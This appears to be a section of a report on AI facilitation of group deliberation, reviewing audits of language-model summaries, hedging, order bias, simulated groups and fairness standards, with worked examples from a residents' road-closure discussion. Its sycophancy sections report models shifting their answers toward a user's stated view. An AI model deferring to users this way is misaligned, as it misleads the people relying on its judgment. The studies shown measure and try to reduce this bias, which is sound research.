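| Check the bus routes first | 1/4 × 4/5 = 0.20 | 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.30 |

Nobody has changed a vote, but the winner depends on whether the software treats Chloe's support as coming from an ally or an opponent.

If the sides are known in advance, the facilitator can use those instead. Konya and colleagues did this with three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. In a meeting, the sides might be two departments, or landlords and tenants. One person's vote would still affect the result a lot.

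Blair and colleagues suggest a score that doesn't require dividing people into groups. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it takes the share of all statements on which the two differ, then adds up these shares. Suppose the residents have voted on ten statements, and Ana and Eve differ on eight. A statement that only Ana and Eve approve of scores 0.8. If each pair among Ana, Ben and Chloe differs on two statements, a statement that only those three approve of scores 3 × 0.2, or 0.6. Blair and colleagues also scale the total, which doesn't affect the ranking. In their tests on larger datasets, the ranking was much more stable than Polis's when votes were missing.

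The first statement wins with two supporters out of five, so the score is better for choosing what to discuss than for making the decision. Members who write a lot can also skew the score. If two residents differ on one of four statements, their disagreement is 0.25. If Ana then adds eight more versions of the statement they differ on, it rises to 9/12, or 0.75, and anything the two agree on looks like agreement between opponents. The facilitator would have to merge duplicates before scoring.

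None of the live trials described earlier gave the facilitator a score like this, so the score's effect on dominant members is unknown. A sensible trial could have each member privately contribute the same number of statements and then mark every statement "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The facilitator could raise a point that two frequent opponents both accept, without naming either person, and ask what the unsure members would need to know. It shouldn't use the score to decide which factual claims to mention, because a fact that only one member knows is likely to leave everyone else unsure.

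## Audits of how language models treat confident, hedged and minority contributions

Anyone can recalculate a bridging score by hand to see why a statement ranked first, but a language model's summary can't be checked this way, so researchers audit models by comparing their inputs with their outputs. These audits matter for AI facilitators because they inherit the tendencies of the models they run on. In the audits, summaries covered minority opinions less well than others and often made tentative claims sound firmer. Models also tended to side with users who stated a firm view, although this depended a lot on how the users phrased it.

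### Two kinds of minority opinion

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, summarize public opinion. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then judged a model's summary of other people's opinions. The researchers used these judgments to train a small scoring model that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

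To study minority opinions more closely, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, US tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways. In the first, the writer had to say that their opinion differed from most Americans'. In the second, software compared the meanings of the texts and picked out the most unusual among those with the same stance or theme.

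The models represented both kinds of minority opinion less well than other opinions. With the self-reported definition, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 of a point on the human judges' five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI. With the automatic definition, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the automatic definition gave an average gap of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. Every model had a gap of between 0.031 and 0.040, so switching models would hardly have helped.

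The two definitions covered largely different people, with less than 10 per cent overlap. One participant made the unusual argument that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but did not feel part of a minority. Another felt part of a minority after writing that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help, although many others had written something similar.

According to the study, self-reported minority opinions often contain phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may make them easier for a model to overlook. The researchers based this on reading examples and didn't count hedges or compare firm and hedged versions of the same opinion. Vague opinions are also harder for the scoring model to match to a summary, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. The model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with human judgments, though general-purpose language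 models did worse.

### Speakers in the middle of a debate

The same study checked whether an opinion's place in the list affected how well GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B represented it. Its introduction lists order bias among the problems found, but the test showed no consistent pattern.

By contrast, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* found strong order effects in four of its five models. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. It measured how well a summary represented each speaker by having a separate model reconstruct what that person had said from the summary alone, then using software to score how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. This method catches errors that ordinary similarity scores largely miss. In a toy debate about buying doughnuts, swapping a supporter's and an opponent's positions lowered an ordinary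 score only from 0.79 to 0.72, but the speaker-by-speaker score fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

The researchers tried to correct the order effects with *hierarchical summarising*. The model first summarises each speech separately, listing its issue, position, argument and proposal. The one-level version then merges these summaries. The two-level version summarises all the issues together, all the positions together and so on, before merging the results. The table shows the scores implied by the study's fitted equations for a speaker at each point in a debate.

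| Model and method | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two-level | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Phi-4, whole debate at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4, one-level | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, two-level | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With two levels, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the middle speaker better and the first speaker somewhat worse. Phi-4 treated everyone almost equally but represented all of them poorly, so an audit should report how well speakers are represented overall as well as the differences between them. With only one level, Phi-4 favoured the last speaker far more than before.

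Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not reduce the order effects. For GPT-5, which had little order bias to begin with, the instruction lowered the score of a speaker in the middle from about 0.42 to 0.28. With hierarchical summarising, speakers of languages with less text online still fared worse, and the Claude models still covered left-of-centre parties more fully.

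The two studies may disagree about order because they measured different things. In a list of 1,000 opinions, many are similar, so a summary can represent someone in the middle of the list by mentioning a similar opinion from elsewhere in it. The parliamentary study counted a point only if the summary attributed it to the right speaker. A fact that only one member knows is closer to the parliamentary case, because nobody else's contribution can substitute for it. The studies also used different models, and GPT-5 mini may share GPT-5's relative lack of order bias.

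### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

A summary can include someone's point and still misrepresent how sure they were. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by asking five models to rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models were GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and a version of Gemini 3.1. In one case, a radiologist listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, and Qwen3's rewrite stated it as the cause.

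Their measure, *certainty distortion*, is the percentage of rewritten texts that sound either more certain or less certain than the original. GPT-5.4 mini compared each pair with the original unlabeled, then compared them again in reverse order. In a check with 129 people, its answers matched the average human rating better than a typical individual's did, although people often disagreed with one another.

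When the models paraphrased scientific findings, 38 to 64 per cent of their paraphrases differed in certainty from the originals. Rewriting the findings as newspaper reports raised this to as much as 75 per cent. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase a text's certainty as to reduce it. The changes to the medical sentences also built up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. An AI facilitator that keeps updating its own earlier summary could have the same problem. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

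*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) examined speech, which is closer to a meeting. The researchers used Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, to summarise the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos on YouTube. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", were much less frequent in the summaries than in the transcripts, while formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", were slightly more frequent.

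However, the summaries also used fewer words that express certainty, so they did not simply sound more confident. They read more like polished explanations, with more institutional and technical vocabulary, which may have made false claims look more credible. A second model, asked to identify misleading videos, missed 1 of 64 when it read the full transcripts and 32 when it read the summaries.

Extracting sentences in their original wording did not significantly change the rate of hedges, but in eight videos that one of the researchers checked by hand, it found only 23 per cent of the relevant sentences. An AI facilitator that quotes people would therefore keep their hedges but might omit more of their points.

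Models may also rate hedged answers lower. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven models, including Llama 70B, Phi-4 and Command R+, confident and hedged versions of the same job-interview answers. The confident versions averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20 per cent lower. (The abstract's figure of 25.6 per cent matches how much higher the confident versions scored.) The models' overall assessments criticised missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, although the content was meant to be the same.

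An employer might reasonably want a candidate to sound sure. A facilitator doesn't normally grade anyone, but it does have to decide which points are substantial enough to mention. If it treats a hedge as a lack of substance, it will leave out some points because of how people phrased them.

### Deference to a certain user

Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it shifts its answers towards the user's view whether or not that view is right. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how sycophancy depends on how certain the user sounds. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 4B on moral dilemmas, debate questions and choices between two written answers.

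Each question appeared with a remark in favour of one answer and with a matching remark against it, such as "It is certainly the case" and "It is certainly not the case". Neither remark added any evidence. The score is

S = log₁₀[(P₁ + τ) / (P₂ + τ)],

where P₁ is how often the model gives the answer after a remark in its favour, P₂ is how often it gives the same answer after a remark against it, and τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a model says yes 80 per cent of the time after the first remark and 40 per cent after the second, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A score of zero means that the remark made no difference.

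On the moral dilemmas, which asked whether someone had behaved badly, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, meaning it was about 3.3 times as likely to blame the person when the user did so as when the user said the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, a ratio of about 1.3. Firmer remarks generally had more effect. With plain statements, Mistral's score rose from 0.54 for "I think maybe" to 0.68 for "I think probably" and 0.70 for "I'm certain", so most of the effect was present even when the user sounded unsure.

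Claude Haiku 4.5 went the other way on debate questions, with an average score of −0.35 when the user sounded certain. It was then less likely to say yes to someone who favoured yes. (Very high scores need care. Mistral's highest, 5.97, means that it almost never chose an answer the user had rejected, and the exact figure depends on the value of τ.)

Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama worse. A longer prompt brought most scores close to zero. It gave ten worked examples and had the model consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence. A facilitator could run a similar check by redrafting its summary as if the most confident member had argued the other side, but the study did not test this on group discussions.

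### "Right?" and "maybe?"

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) found a pattern that seems to contradict *SWAY*. The October 2026 version covers 106 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about both options in each decision, so any preference a model had between them cancelled out.

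| What the user writes | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | about 72% |

Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?". In most model families, older versions agreed with "right?" at least as often as with the neutral question, while newer versions agreed with "right?" less often. But when the user announced a choice, agreement rose in 105 models, including those that most resisted "right?".

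Models may agree more with "maybe?" partly because they can agree that each of two names might be the better choice. Parikh therefore also compared "I should go with Luna, right?" and "I should go with Luna, maybe?" with the question "Should I go with Luna?". Relative to the question, "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points and "maybe?" raised it by 4, so most of the gap came from resistance to the confident version. The study doesn't show whether a model that says no disagrees or merely declines to choose.

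The two studies' results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. Bhalla and Gligorić compared remarks for and against an answer, mostly phrased as statements or instructions. Parikh mainly compared two ways of asking for agreement. Together, the studies suggest that models often go along with someone who states a view, but that recent models may resist someone who presses them to confirm it. If this carries over to meetings, "We're closing the road" would influence an AI facilitator more than "We should close the road, right?", although both speakers sound sure.

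### From one user to several members

Both studies gave the model a single user, so they don't show that a facilitator would favour a confident member over the others in a group. A model can please a lone user by agreeing, but in a group, agreeing with one member may mean disagreeing with another. A facilitator may also see firm statements on both sides, and it is usually instructed to stay neutral.

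Neutral instructions don't guarantee neutral facilitation, though, because a facilitator can favour someone without stating an opinion. It could mention Ana's proposal first, describe Eve's objection as a "concern" or ask only Eve for evidence. In the charity trial described earlier, facilitators appeared to steer groups just by restating proposals. A direct test would need at least two members who disagree, and would vary only how certain they sound while keeping each side's arguments the same.

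### Simulated groups agree too often

Testing a facilitator on simulated people, with a language model playing each member, would be cheap, but the results could mislead. Shao (2026) shows why in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. The study replayed 100 real online discussions of a logic puzzle in which people decide which of several cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated member started with the answer that a real participant had given before the discussion. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a chat mode and a reasoning mode.

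Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51 per cent ended in complete agreement, compared with 85 per cent of their simulated counterparts in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "candle", 99 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups agreed, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

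The simulated members were also poor stand-ins for quiet or stubborn people. About 20 per cent of the humans never posted, compared with 0.2 per cent of the simulated members. Only 35 per cent of the simulated members in chat mode, and 17 per cent in reasoning mode, kept their assigned starting answer throughout. A facilitator tested on them would have almost no silent members to draw out, and could get credit for agreement that would have happened anyway.

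The error may not always go in this direction. In a small test with five Japanese student groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated members held on to their opinions more stubbornly than the real students. An organiser therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement.

### A matched-text test

A test on fixed transcripts avoids simulated people altogether, because only the facilitator has to respond. It extends the hedging test described earlier for AI-drafted group statements, and the method that Kharchenko and colleagues used for interview answers, to discussions with several speakers:

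1. Write each contribution in a certain and a hedged version of about the same length. Ask people to check that both contain the same facts and reasons.
2. Assemble transcripts that mix certain and hedged contributions. Rotate the speakers' names and the order, so that each version appears equally often under every name and in every position.
3. Run every transcript several times with the facilitator's actual instructions.
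4. Record whether the output mentions each contribution, where it does so and how certain it makes the point sound.

For coverage, the effect of sounding certain is

D = (1/n) × Σ(Cᵢ − Hᵢ).

Here n is the number of contributions, Cᵢ is the percentage of outputs that mention contribution i when its speaker sounds certain, and Hᵢ is the percentage that mention it when the speaker hedges. The table uses invented numbers.

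| Contribution | Certain version mentioned | Hedged version mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars hit three people here last year | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| The shops could lose customers | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| A bus for disabled passengers uses this road | 74% | 52% | 22 points |

D is (2 + 6 + 22)/3, or 10 points. This average obscures the most serious problem, which is the 22-point drop when the contribution about the bus is hedged. The researcher can also check the same outputs for order effects by comparing how often a contribution is mentioned when it comes first, in the middle or last.

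The formula also works for order if the researcher replaces the percentages with each contribution's average place in the output. Wording needs a different comparison, because a faithful summary should sound less certain when the speaker did. The researcher should compare each output with what the speaker said, and count how often the output sounds more certain than the speaker and how often it sounds less certain. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes suitable questions for this, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" or presents a speculative idea as established fact.

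Some transcripts should also contain a dispute in which one speaker has better evidence. For example, one resident saw the bus on the road this morning, while another, citing a two-year-old timetable, says it no longer runs there. In half of these transcripts the witness sounds certain and the other resident hedges, and the other half reverse this. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows how often the summary gives more weight to each kind of speaker, excluding ties.

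| | Better evidence | Worse evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds certain | 80% | 45% |
| Hedges | 55% | 20% |

Better evidence raises a speaker's chance of getting more weight from this facilitator by 35 percentage points, and sounding certain raises it by 25. The facilitator still favours the weaker evidence in 45 per cent of the disputes where the speaker with that evidence sounds surer. When the speaker with the better evidence sounds surer, it favours that speaker 80 per cent of the time. A facilitator that discounted everyone who sounded certain would do badly in those disputes, though it might do well when the speaker with the better evidence hedges.

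Treating a hedged statement differently from a confident one is not always bias. "I think I saw the bus this morning" is weaker testimony than "I saw the bus this morning", and a model may reasonably treat it with more caution in a summary. That caution should affect how the model words the point or whether it suggests checking it, but it is a poor reason to leave the point out.

People should also score a sample of the outputs. If a language model does all the scoring, it may mark down hedged contributions, as the models in the interview study did, and the researcher would mistake the scorer's bias for the facilitator's.

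## Standards of fair facilitation and how to measure each

The matched-text test can show that an AI facilitator treats confident and hedged contributions differently, but someone still has to decide which differences are unfair. Political theorists and practising facilitators have defended four standards: equal airtime, an equal opportunity to be heard, influence through reasons, and influence according to reliability. These standards lead to different advice in the road example, and a discussion can be acceptable by one and poor by another.

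### Equal airtime

The simplest standard is to give every member the same share of the discussion. A facilitator can apply it with a clock or a word count, without judging anyone's arguments, and can announce it before anyone knows whom it will restrain. Extinction Rebellion's *Main Facilitator*, a guide to running public assemblies, sets the same time limits for dominant speakers as for quieter ones. In Extinction Rebellion's script for small groups, the facilitator announces at the start that everyone will speak uninterrupted for a set number of minutes. Speaking time also matters for status, since the people who spoke most in Karpowitz and colleagues' groups tended to get the most votes for influence.

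In the road discussion, an AI facilitator following this standard would run a *go-around*, in which each resident posts once before anyone posts again. After Ana had used her share, the facilitator would ask her to wait.

The Gini coefficient measures how far a group is from equal airtime:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (n² × m)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two members' shares, the sum includes each pair once, n is the number of members and m is their average share. The residents' shares are 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, so m is 20. Ana's share differs from the others' by 15, 20, 30 and 35 points. Ben's differs from the remaining three by 5, 15 and 20. Chloe's differs from Dev's and Eve's by 10 and 15, and Dev's differs from Eve's by 5. These ten differences add up to 170, and 170 / (25 × 20) is 0.34.

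The highest possible Gini for a group of n people is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for a group of five and 0.67 for a group of three. To compare groups of different sizes, a researcher can divide each group's Gini by the maximum for its size. The road discussion then scores 0.43. The three-person groups in Córdova and colleagues' hiring trial, which had a Gini of about 0.19, score 0.29.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* uses the variance in turns, which has a different drawback because it can rise just from a discussion running longer. If three members take 2, 4 and 6 turns, and a longer discussion doubles these to 4, 8 and 12, the variance quadruples although nobody's share has changed, while the Gini coefficient stays at 0.22.

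The best objection to equal airtime is that silence may be a choice. *Facilitative Listening Skills* (Kaner, 2014), a chapter of a handbook for facilitators, advises them to invite quiet members to speak but to accept a refusal graciously, because "everyone is entitled to choose whether and when to participate". The chapter also lists reasons for silence that a facilitator should address. Some people fear seeming rude or competitive, some are new and unsure what is acceptable, and some think their ideas aren't as good as other people's. Eve's 5 per cent would be the same whether she was afraid to say more or had said all she wanted to.

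The Gini coefficient can also improve without benefiting Eve. Suppose the residents wrote 1,000 words, 400 of them Ana's. If the facilitator had stopped Ana at 250, the coefficient would have fallen from 0.34 to 0.26, but Eve would still have written 50 words.

A defender can reply that the standard requires only that everyone be offered equal time, with a right to pass. This answers the objection, but it makes real chances to speak matter more than word counts. Unequal airtime is then a warning sign, and a facilitator that notices it can ask all the members privately whether they left anything unsaid and, if so, why.

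### Equal opportunity to be heard

The standard of equal opportunity is that each member should have a fair chance to speak and to have the others consider what they say, whether or not they persuade anyone. Time to speak is not enough, because the others may ignore what a member says. Many political theorists, including Jack Knight and James Johnson, understand political equality as an equal opportunity to influence decisions. According to *Which conception of political equality do deliberative mini-publics promote?*, equality of voice usually means the same thing in mini-publics, small groups of citizens who meet to discuss an issue.

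Under this standard, Eve may stay quiet if she prefers, and Ana may win if she has the better case, but Eve must not lose because nobody listened to her. Some philosophers would go further and equalise influence, because a minority can get a fair hearing every time and still always lose. In a discussion, however, that would mean limiting how much a good argument can persuade people.

Lynn Sanders, Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser explain why giving everyone a chance to speak isn't enough. Sanders argued in 1997 that some citizens are better than others at putting their case in rational terms, so a process that rewards this skill can be undemocratic. Young wrote the same year, in a passage that Kim quotes, that the norms of deliberation "privilege speech that is formal, and general". Scudder (2015) summarises the three theorists' shared conclusion that allowing only rational argument favours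 people in power and excludes groups who rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric.

Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, raises a related objection to Habermas's account of public debate, in which citizens set aside differences of birth and wealth. Fraser argues that these citizens only talk *as if* they were equals. The rules of style and decorum are signs of status, and keep women and working-class people from taking part on equal terms even when nothing formally excludes them. Fraser mentions research on settings such as faculty meetings, where men interrupted more and took longer turns, and women's contributions more often got no response.

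Hedging can raise the same problem, though it isn't always a sign of low status. A rule such as "state your point clearly and back it up" favours people who have practice at sounding sure, even though it seems neutral. Kaner similarly observes from experience that groups become impatient with shy or nervous members who speak haltingly, and then stop listening to the substance of their ideas.

Polletta and Chen (2013), in *Gender and Public Talk*, dispute how general this problem is. They studied organised public forums in the United States, where citizens discuss matters such as health care and urban planning, and found that women took part as actively and influentially as men. Men and women differed in style, but this did not lead to inequality. Polletta and Chen attribute the result to the character of the forums, whose organisers often come from professions with many women and encourage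 people to express emotion and listen with empathy. Neither the facilitators' efforts to equalise participation nor the topics explained it.

The paper also cites an earlier study of two online forums about feminism. One had an impersonal, antagonistic style and attracted mainly men, while the other was personal and supportive and attracted women. Since both forums covered the same topic, their tone probably affected who joined.

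This evidence limits the critics' claim but doesn't undermine the standard. If a setting can put some styles of speech at a disadvantage, it can also make them acceptable, and an AI facilitator helps set the tone with every message it posts. But Polletta and Chen compared men with women, so their findings may not apply to people who hedge. They also warn that the features that attract women to these forums may reduce their effect on policy.

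Eve's remark about the bus is a good test of this standard in the road discussion, because nobody else knew about the bus. The facilitator should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Did Eve have a chance to say it, at a point when it could still affect the outcome?
2. Did another resident respond?
3. Did the response deal with the bus, for example by questioning the claim, checking it or suggesting another route?
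4. Does the summary include the remark, along with Eve's doubt?

A reply of "Thanks, Eve" gets a yes on the second question but not on the third. A flat disagreement can get a yes on both, since someone who replies that the bus stopped running last year has clearly listened.

A researcher can calculate each member's uptake per contribution over the whole discussion. Suppose nobody responded to Eve and the counts were as follows.

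| Member | Contributions | Contributions with uptake from another resident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Chloe | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Eve | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The facilitator's own replies should go in a separate column. Otherwise it could raise every rate to 100 per cent by thanking everyone.

Eve's rate is worrying but far from conclusive. The other four got uptake for 22 of their 33 contributions, or two-thirds. If Eve's two remarks had the same chance, both would go unanswered about one time in nine. A researcher would need to combine many discussions to find out whether groups ignore hesitant members, but the four questions about the bus are useful after a single meeting.

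### Influence through reasons

A group can hear everyone out and still follow the member who has the highest rank or sounds most confident. Habermas's ideal is that people yield only to the "unforced force" of the better argument. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* describes the resulting standard, that each speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons. The paper lists Habermas, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, and Knight and Johnson among the standard's supporters. Knight and Johnson can hold both this view and the previous one, because equal opportunity for influence doesn't settle what should determine who actually has influence.

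The standard explains why unequal influence can be fair. If Ana has read the accident reports and the others change their minds because of what the reports contain, she deserves her influence. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund, 2006) adds a practical benefit: a discussion is likely to produce good decisions when everyone has an equal say, free from prejudice and differences in power, because the result tends to reflect the weight of the reasons.

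But people judge reasons partly by who gives them. Kim describes an experiment in which the same arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who seemed female. Researchers who score arguments can have a similar bias. In Europolis, a Deliberative Poll on European Union policy, working-class participants got lower scores for the quality of their speech, mainly because they didn't mention the global economy, which counted as a sign of concern for the common good, and not because they failed to justify their views.

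A defender can fairly reply that listeners who discount an argument because of the speaker's sex are violating the standard, so the experiment shows why it is needed. But that doesn't give a facilitator a way to measure the strength of a reason without taking sides. The facilitator can instead make sure that people share their reasons before they decide. In the road discussion, it could ask each resident for their main reason, list the reasons for and against closure together, and ask what would change anyone's mind.

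An obvious way to measure Ana's influence is to ask how far the others moved towards her. Before the discussion, the other four residents rated the closure 7, 4, 3 and 2, an average of 4. Afterwards they rated it 8, 7, 6 and 5, an average of 6.5. Ana started at 9, so they moved

(6.5 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.5,

or half the distance to her position.

The same calculation for Ben shows why this figure is weak evidence of influence. Everyone except Ben started at an average of 4.5 and ended at 6.75. Ben started at 7, so the others moved 2.25 of the 2.5 points towards his position, or 90 per cent of the way. That doesn't make Ben more influential than Ana, because people who move in one direction get closer to everyone who was already further along, and the nearest of those people will always seem to have influenced them most.

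The average for the whole group rose from 5 to 7. If Ana counted as the advantaged member, the domination measure would be 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale used for Deliberative Polls. These figures can't distinguish persuasion from pressure because they record only where people started and finished. Suppose the whole group could see the residents' post-discussion ratings, and a researcher then collected more evidence. The table shows invented results for the four residents other than Ana.

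| | If Ana persuaded them | If they felt pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating shown to the group | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Average private rating the same day | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Average private rating a month later | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Residents who can give a reason for their change of mind | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Private ratings reveal people who went along in public without agreeing, but not people who sincerely adopted Ana's view because she sounded sure. Asking people for their reasons helps identify the second group. Someone who answers "Three people were hurt here last year" is citing evidence, while someone who answers "Ana seemed to know what she was talking about" is relying on her apparent knowledge. That may be sensible if Ana does know, and people can invent reasons after the fact. A later survey shows whether the change in opinion lasted, but opinions also shift because people forget things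 or learn new ones.

As another check, a researcher could tell Chloe about the bus afterwards and ask her to rate her support again. If it fell from 7 to 4, she hadn't taken account of everything the group knew when she gave her earlier rating.

### Influence according to reliability

If the aim is a correct decision, perhaps the members who are right most often should have more influence. Méndez (2014), in *Equal Opportunity and Good Democratic Outcomes*, argues that better outcomes require some participants to have more influence than others, so democracy needs an understanding of equal opportunity that allows for this. In the laboratory, people weight each other's opinions too equally when their skill differs. This supports the claim that better outcomes require unequal influence, at least for questions with right answers.

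To apply the standard, a facilitator needs to know who is reliable, and confidence is a poor guide without a record to compare it with. Suppose Ana and Eve each made ten checkable claims at earlier meetings, and each got seven right. Ana said she was 95 per cent sure of each claim, while Eve said she was 60 per cent sure.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better.

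- Ana: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.27
- Eve: (7 × 0.40² + 3 × 0.60²) / 10 = 0.22

A person who said "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25. By this measure, listeners would have done better to give each claim even odds than to take Ana's certainty at face value. Eve was slightly too cautious, but her stated probabilities were more useful than Ana's.

Track records can also show how much weight one person deserves against several others. Suppose the facilitator privately asks the residents whether a bus uses the road. Eve says yes and the other four say no. Eve has been right about local transport 90 per cent of the time, and each of the others 60 per cent.

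If the two answers are equally likely at first and everyone judges independently, Eve's yes multiplies the odds that the bus exists by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each no multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The final odds are 9 × (2/3)⁴, or about 1.8 to 1, so Eve has a 64 per cent chance of being right even though four people disagree with her. If those four all relied on the same old timetable, their answers would count as one, and her chance would rise to 86 per cent.

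The gap between this figure and what the group believes measures how well the group used its members' knowledge. If the residents' average estimate after the discussion was 30 per cent, it was 34 percentage points below the 64 per cent their records justify.

This approach suits groups that answer the same kind of question repeatedly and later learn the answers, such as a team that forecasts sales or repair costs. A residents' meeting seldom has such records. Ten claims are also too few to measure accuracy precisely, since someone who gets seven right could have a long-run accuracy of anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. People who rarely speak would have the shortest records, so a facilitator that relied on records could end up ignoring the same members as before.

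On questions of value, the standard has no basis. Residents may agree that closing the road would prevent two injuries a year and add 15 minutes to disabled passengers' journeys, but still disagree about whether to close it. Nobody can have a track record on such a choice, and neither Eve's knowledge of bus routes nor Ana's knowledge of accidents gives her extra authority over it. If the facilitator weighted votes on the closure by past accuracy, it would unjustifiably give some residents more say over how to balance safety and access.

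A supporter of the standard can accept this and apply the standard only to factual claims that nobody can check. Looking up the bus route takes a minute and is better than calculating who is likely to know it. In practice, the facilitator's job is to identify the factual questions and have someone check those that could change the decision.

### What the facilitator should do

Of these standards, an equal opportunity to be heard is the best default for an AI facilitator, because the facilitator can apply it without judging who is right or making anyone talk. Concern for reasons and reliability then guides its questions. Professional guidance for human facilitators helps show how to apply these standards in practice, although some of it needs adapting for software that can repeat a claim to everyone within seconds.

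**The facilitator should collect views privately before the discussion.** It can ask each resident for their current view, their main reason, how sure they are and anything the others may not know. Eve's point about the bus would then be on record before Ana's opening speech. Making private decisions reduced the accuracy of pairs with unequal skill in one experiment, so it is probably better to ask for facts and reasons than for a firm verdict.

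In larger consultations, people with less power may also need to talk among themselves first. Fraser argues that without their own places to talk, members of subordinate groups are less able to find words for what they want. Feminist groups, for example, coined terms such as "sexual harassment". A council could let disabled passengers meet separately before the public discussion of the road.

**The facilitator should vary who opens.** Kaner observes that a discussion often follows the lead of the first few speakers. The facilitator could choose the first speaker at random for each topic, which is less awkward than always starting with the quietest member. Experiments by Pulford and colleagues showed that an early proposal sometimes comes from the best-informed person. If the facilitator collects reasons beforehand, this person's evidence can reach the group even if someone else opens.

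**Facilitators should ask confident speakers for their reasons and unsure speakers for their ideas.** If Ana says the road must close, the facilitator can restate her view as an unfinished sentence, as Kaner recommends: "You'd like to close the road now, because…?" This asks for a reason without implying that she lacks one.

If the facilitator demands proof from Eve straight away, she might stop contributing. Asking "Can you say more about the bus?" lets her describe what she saw, and the facilitator can then ask the whole group whether anyone could check the route. Kaner prefers open questions like this to specific ones while a speaker is still working out what they think, because a specific question interrupts their train of thought. Some people also need a few seconds of silence before they risk speaking, so an AI that fills every pause may keep them from contributing.

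When a speaker exaggerates, Kaner advises validating their central point without arguing over its accuracy. This is less suitable here because, although it keeps the speaker on good terms with the group, it may leave a false claim unchallenged. When a decision depends on a claim, the facilitator should ask where it comes from, regardless of who made it or how they said it.

**Summaries should keep hedges and attribution.** A faithful summary would say that Eve thinks, but isn't sure, that a bus for disabled passengers uses the road. Kaner recommends *mirroring*, or repeating a speaker's exact words, when a facilitator most needs to appear neutral. Mirroring also keeps any hedge the speaker used.

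Names matter most for testimony, because the other members need to know whom to ask about the bus. They matter less for an argument anyone can assess, such as that the council could reverse a trial closure, and omitting them from such arguments may reduce bias. If people outside the group will see the summary, members should agree to the use of their names. The International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004) commits facilitators not to report individual members' opinions without consent.

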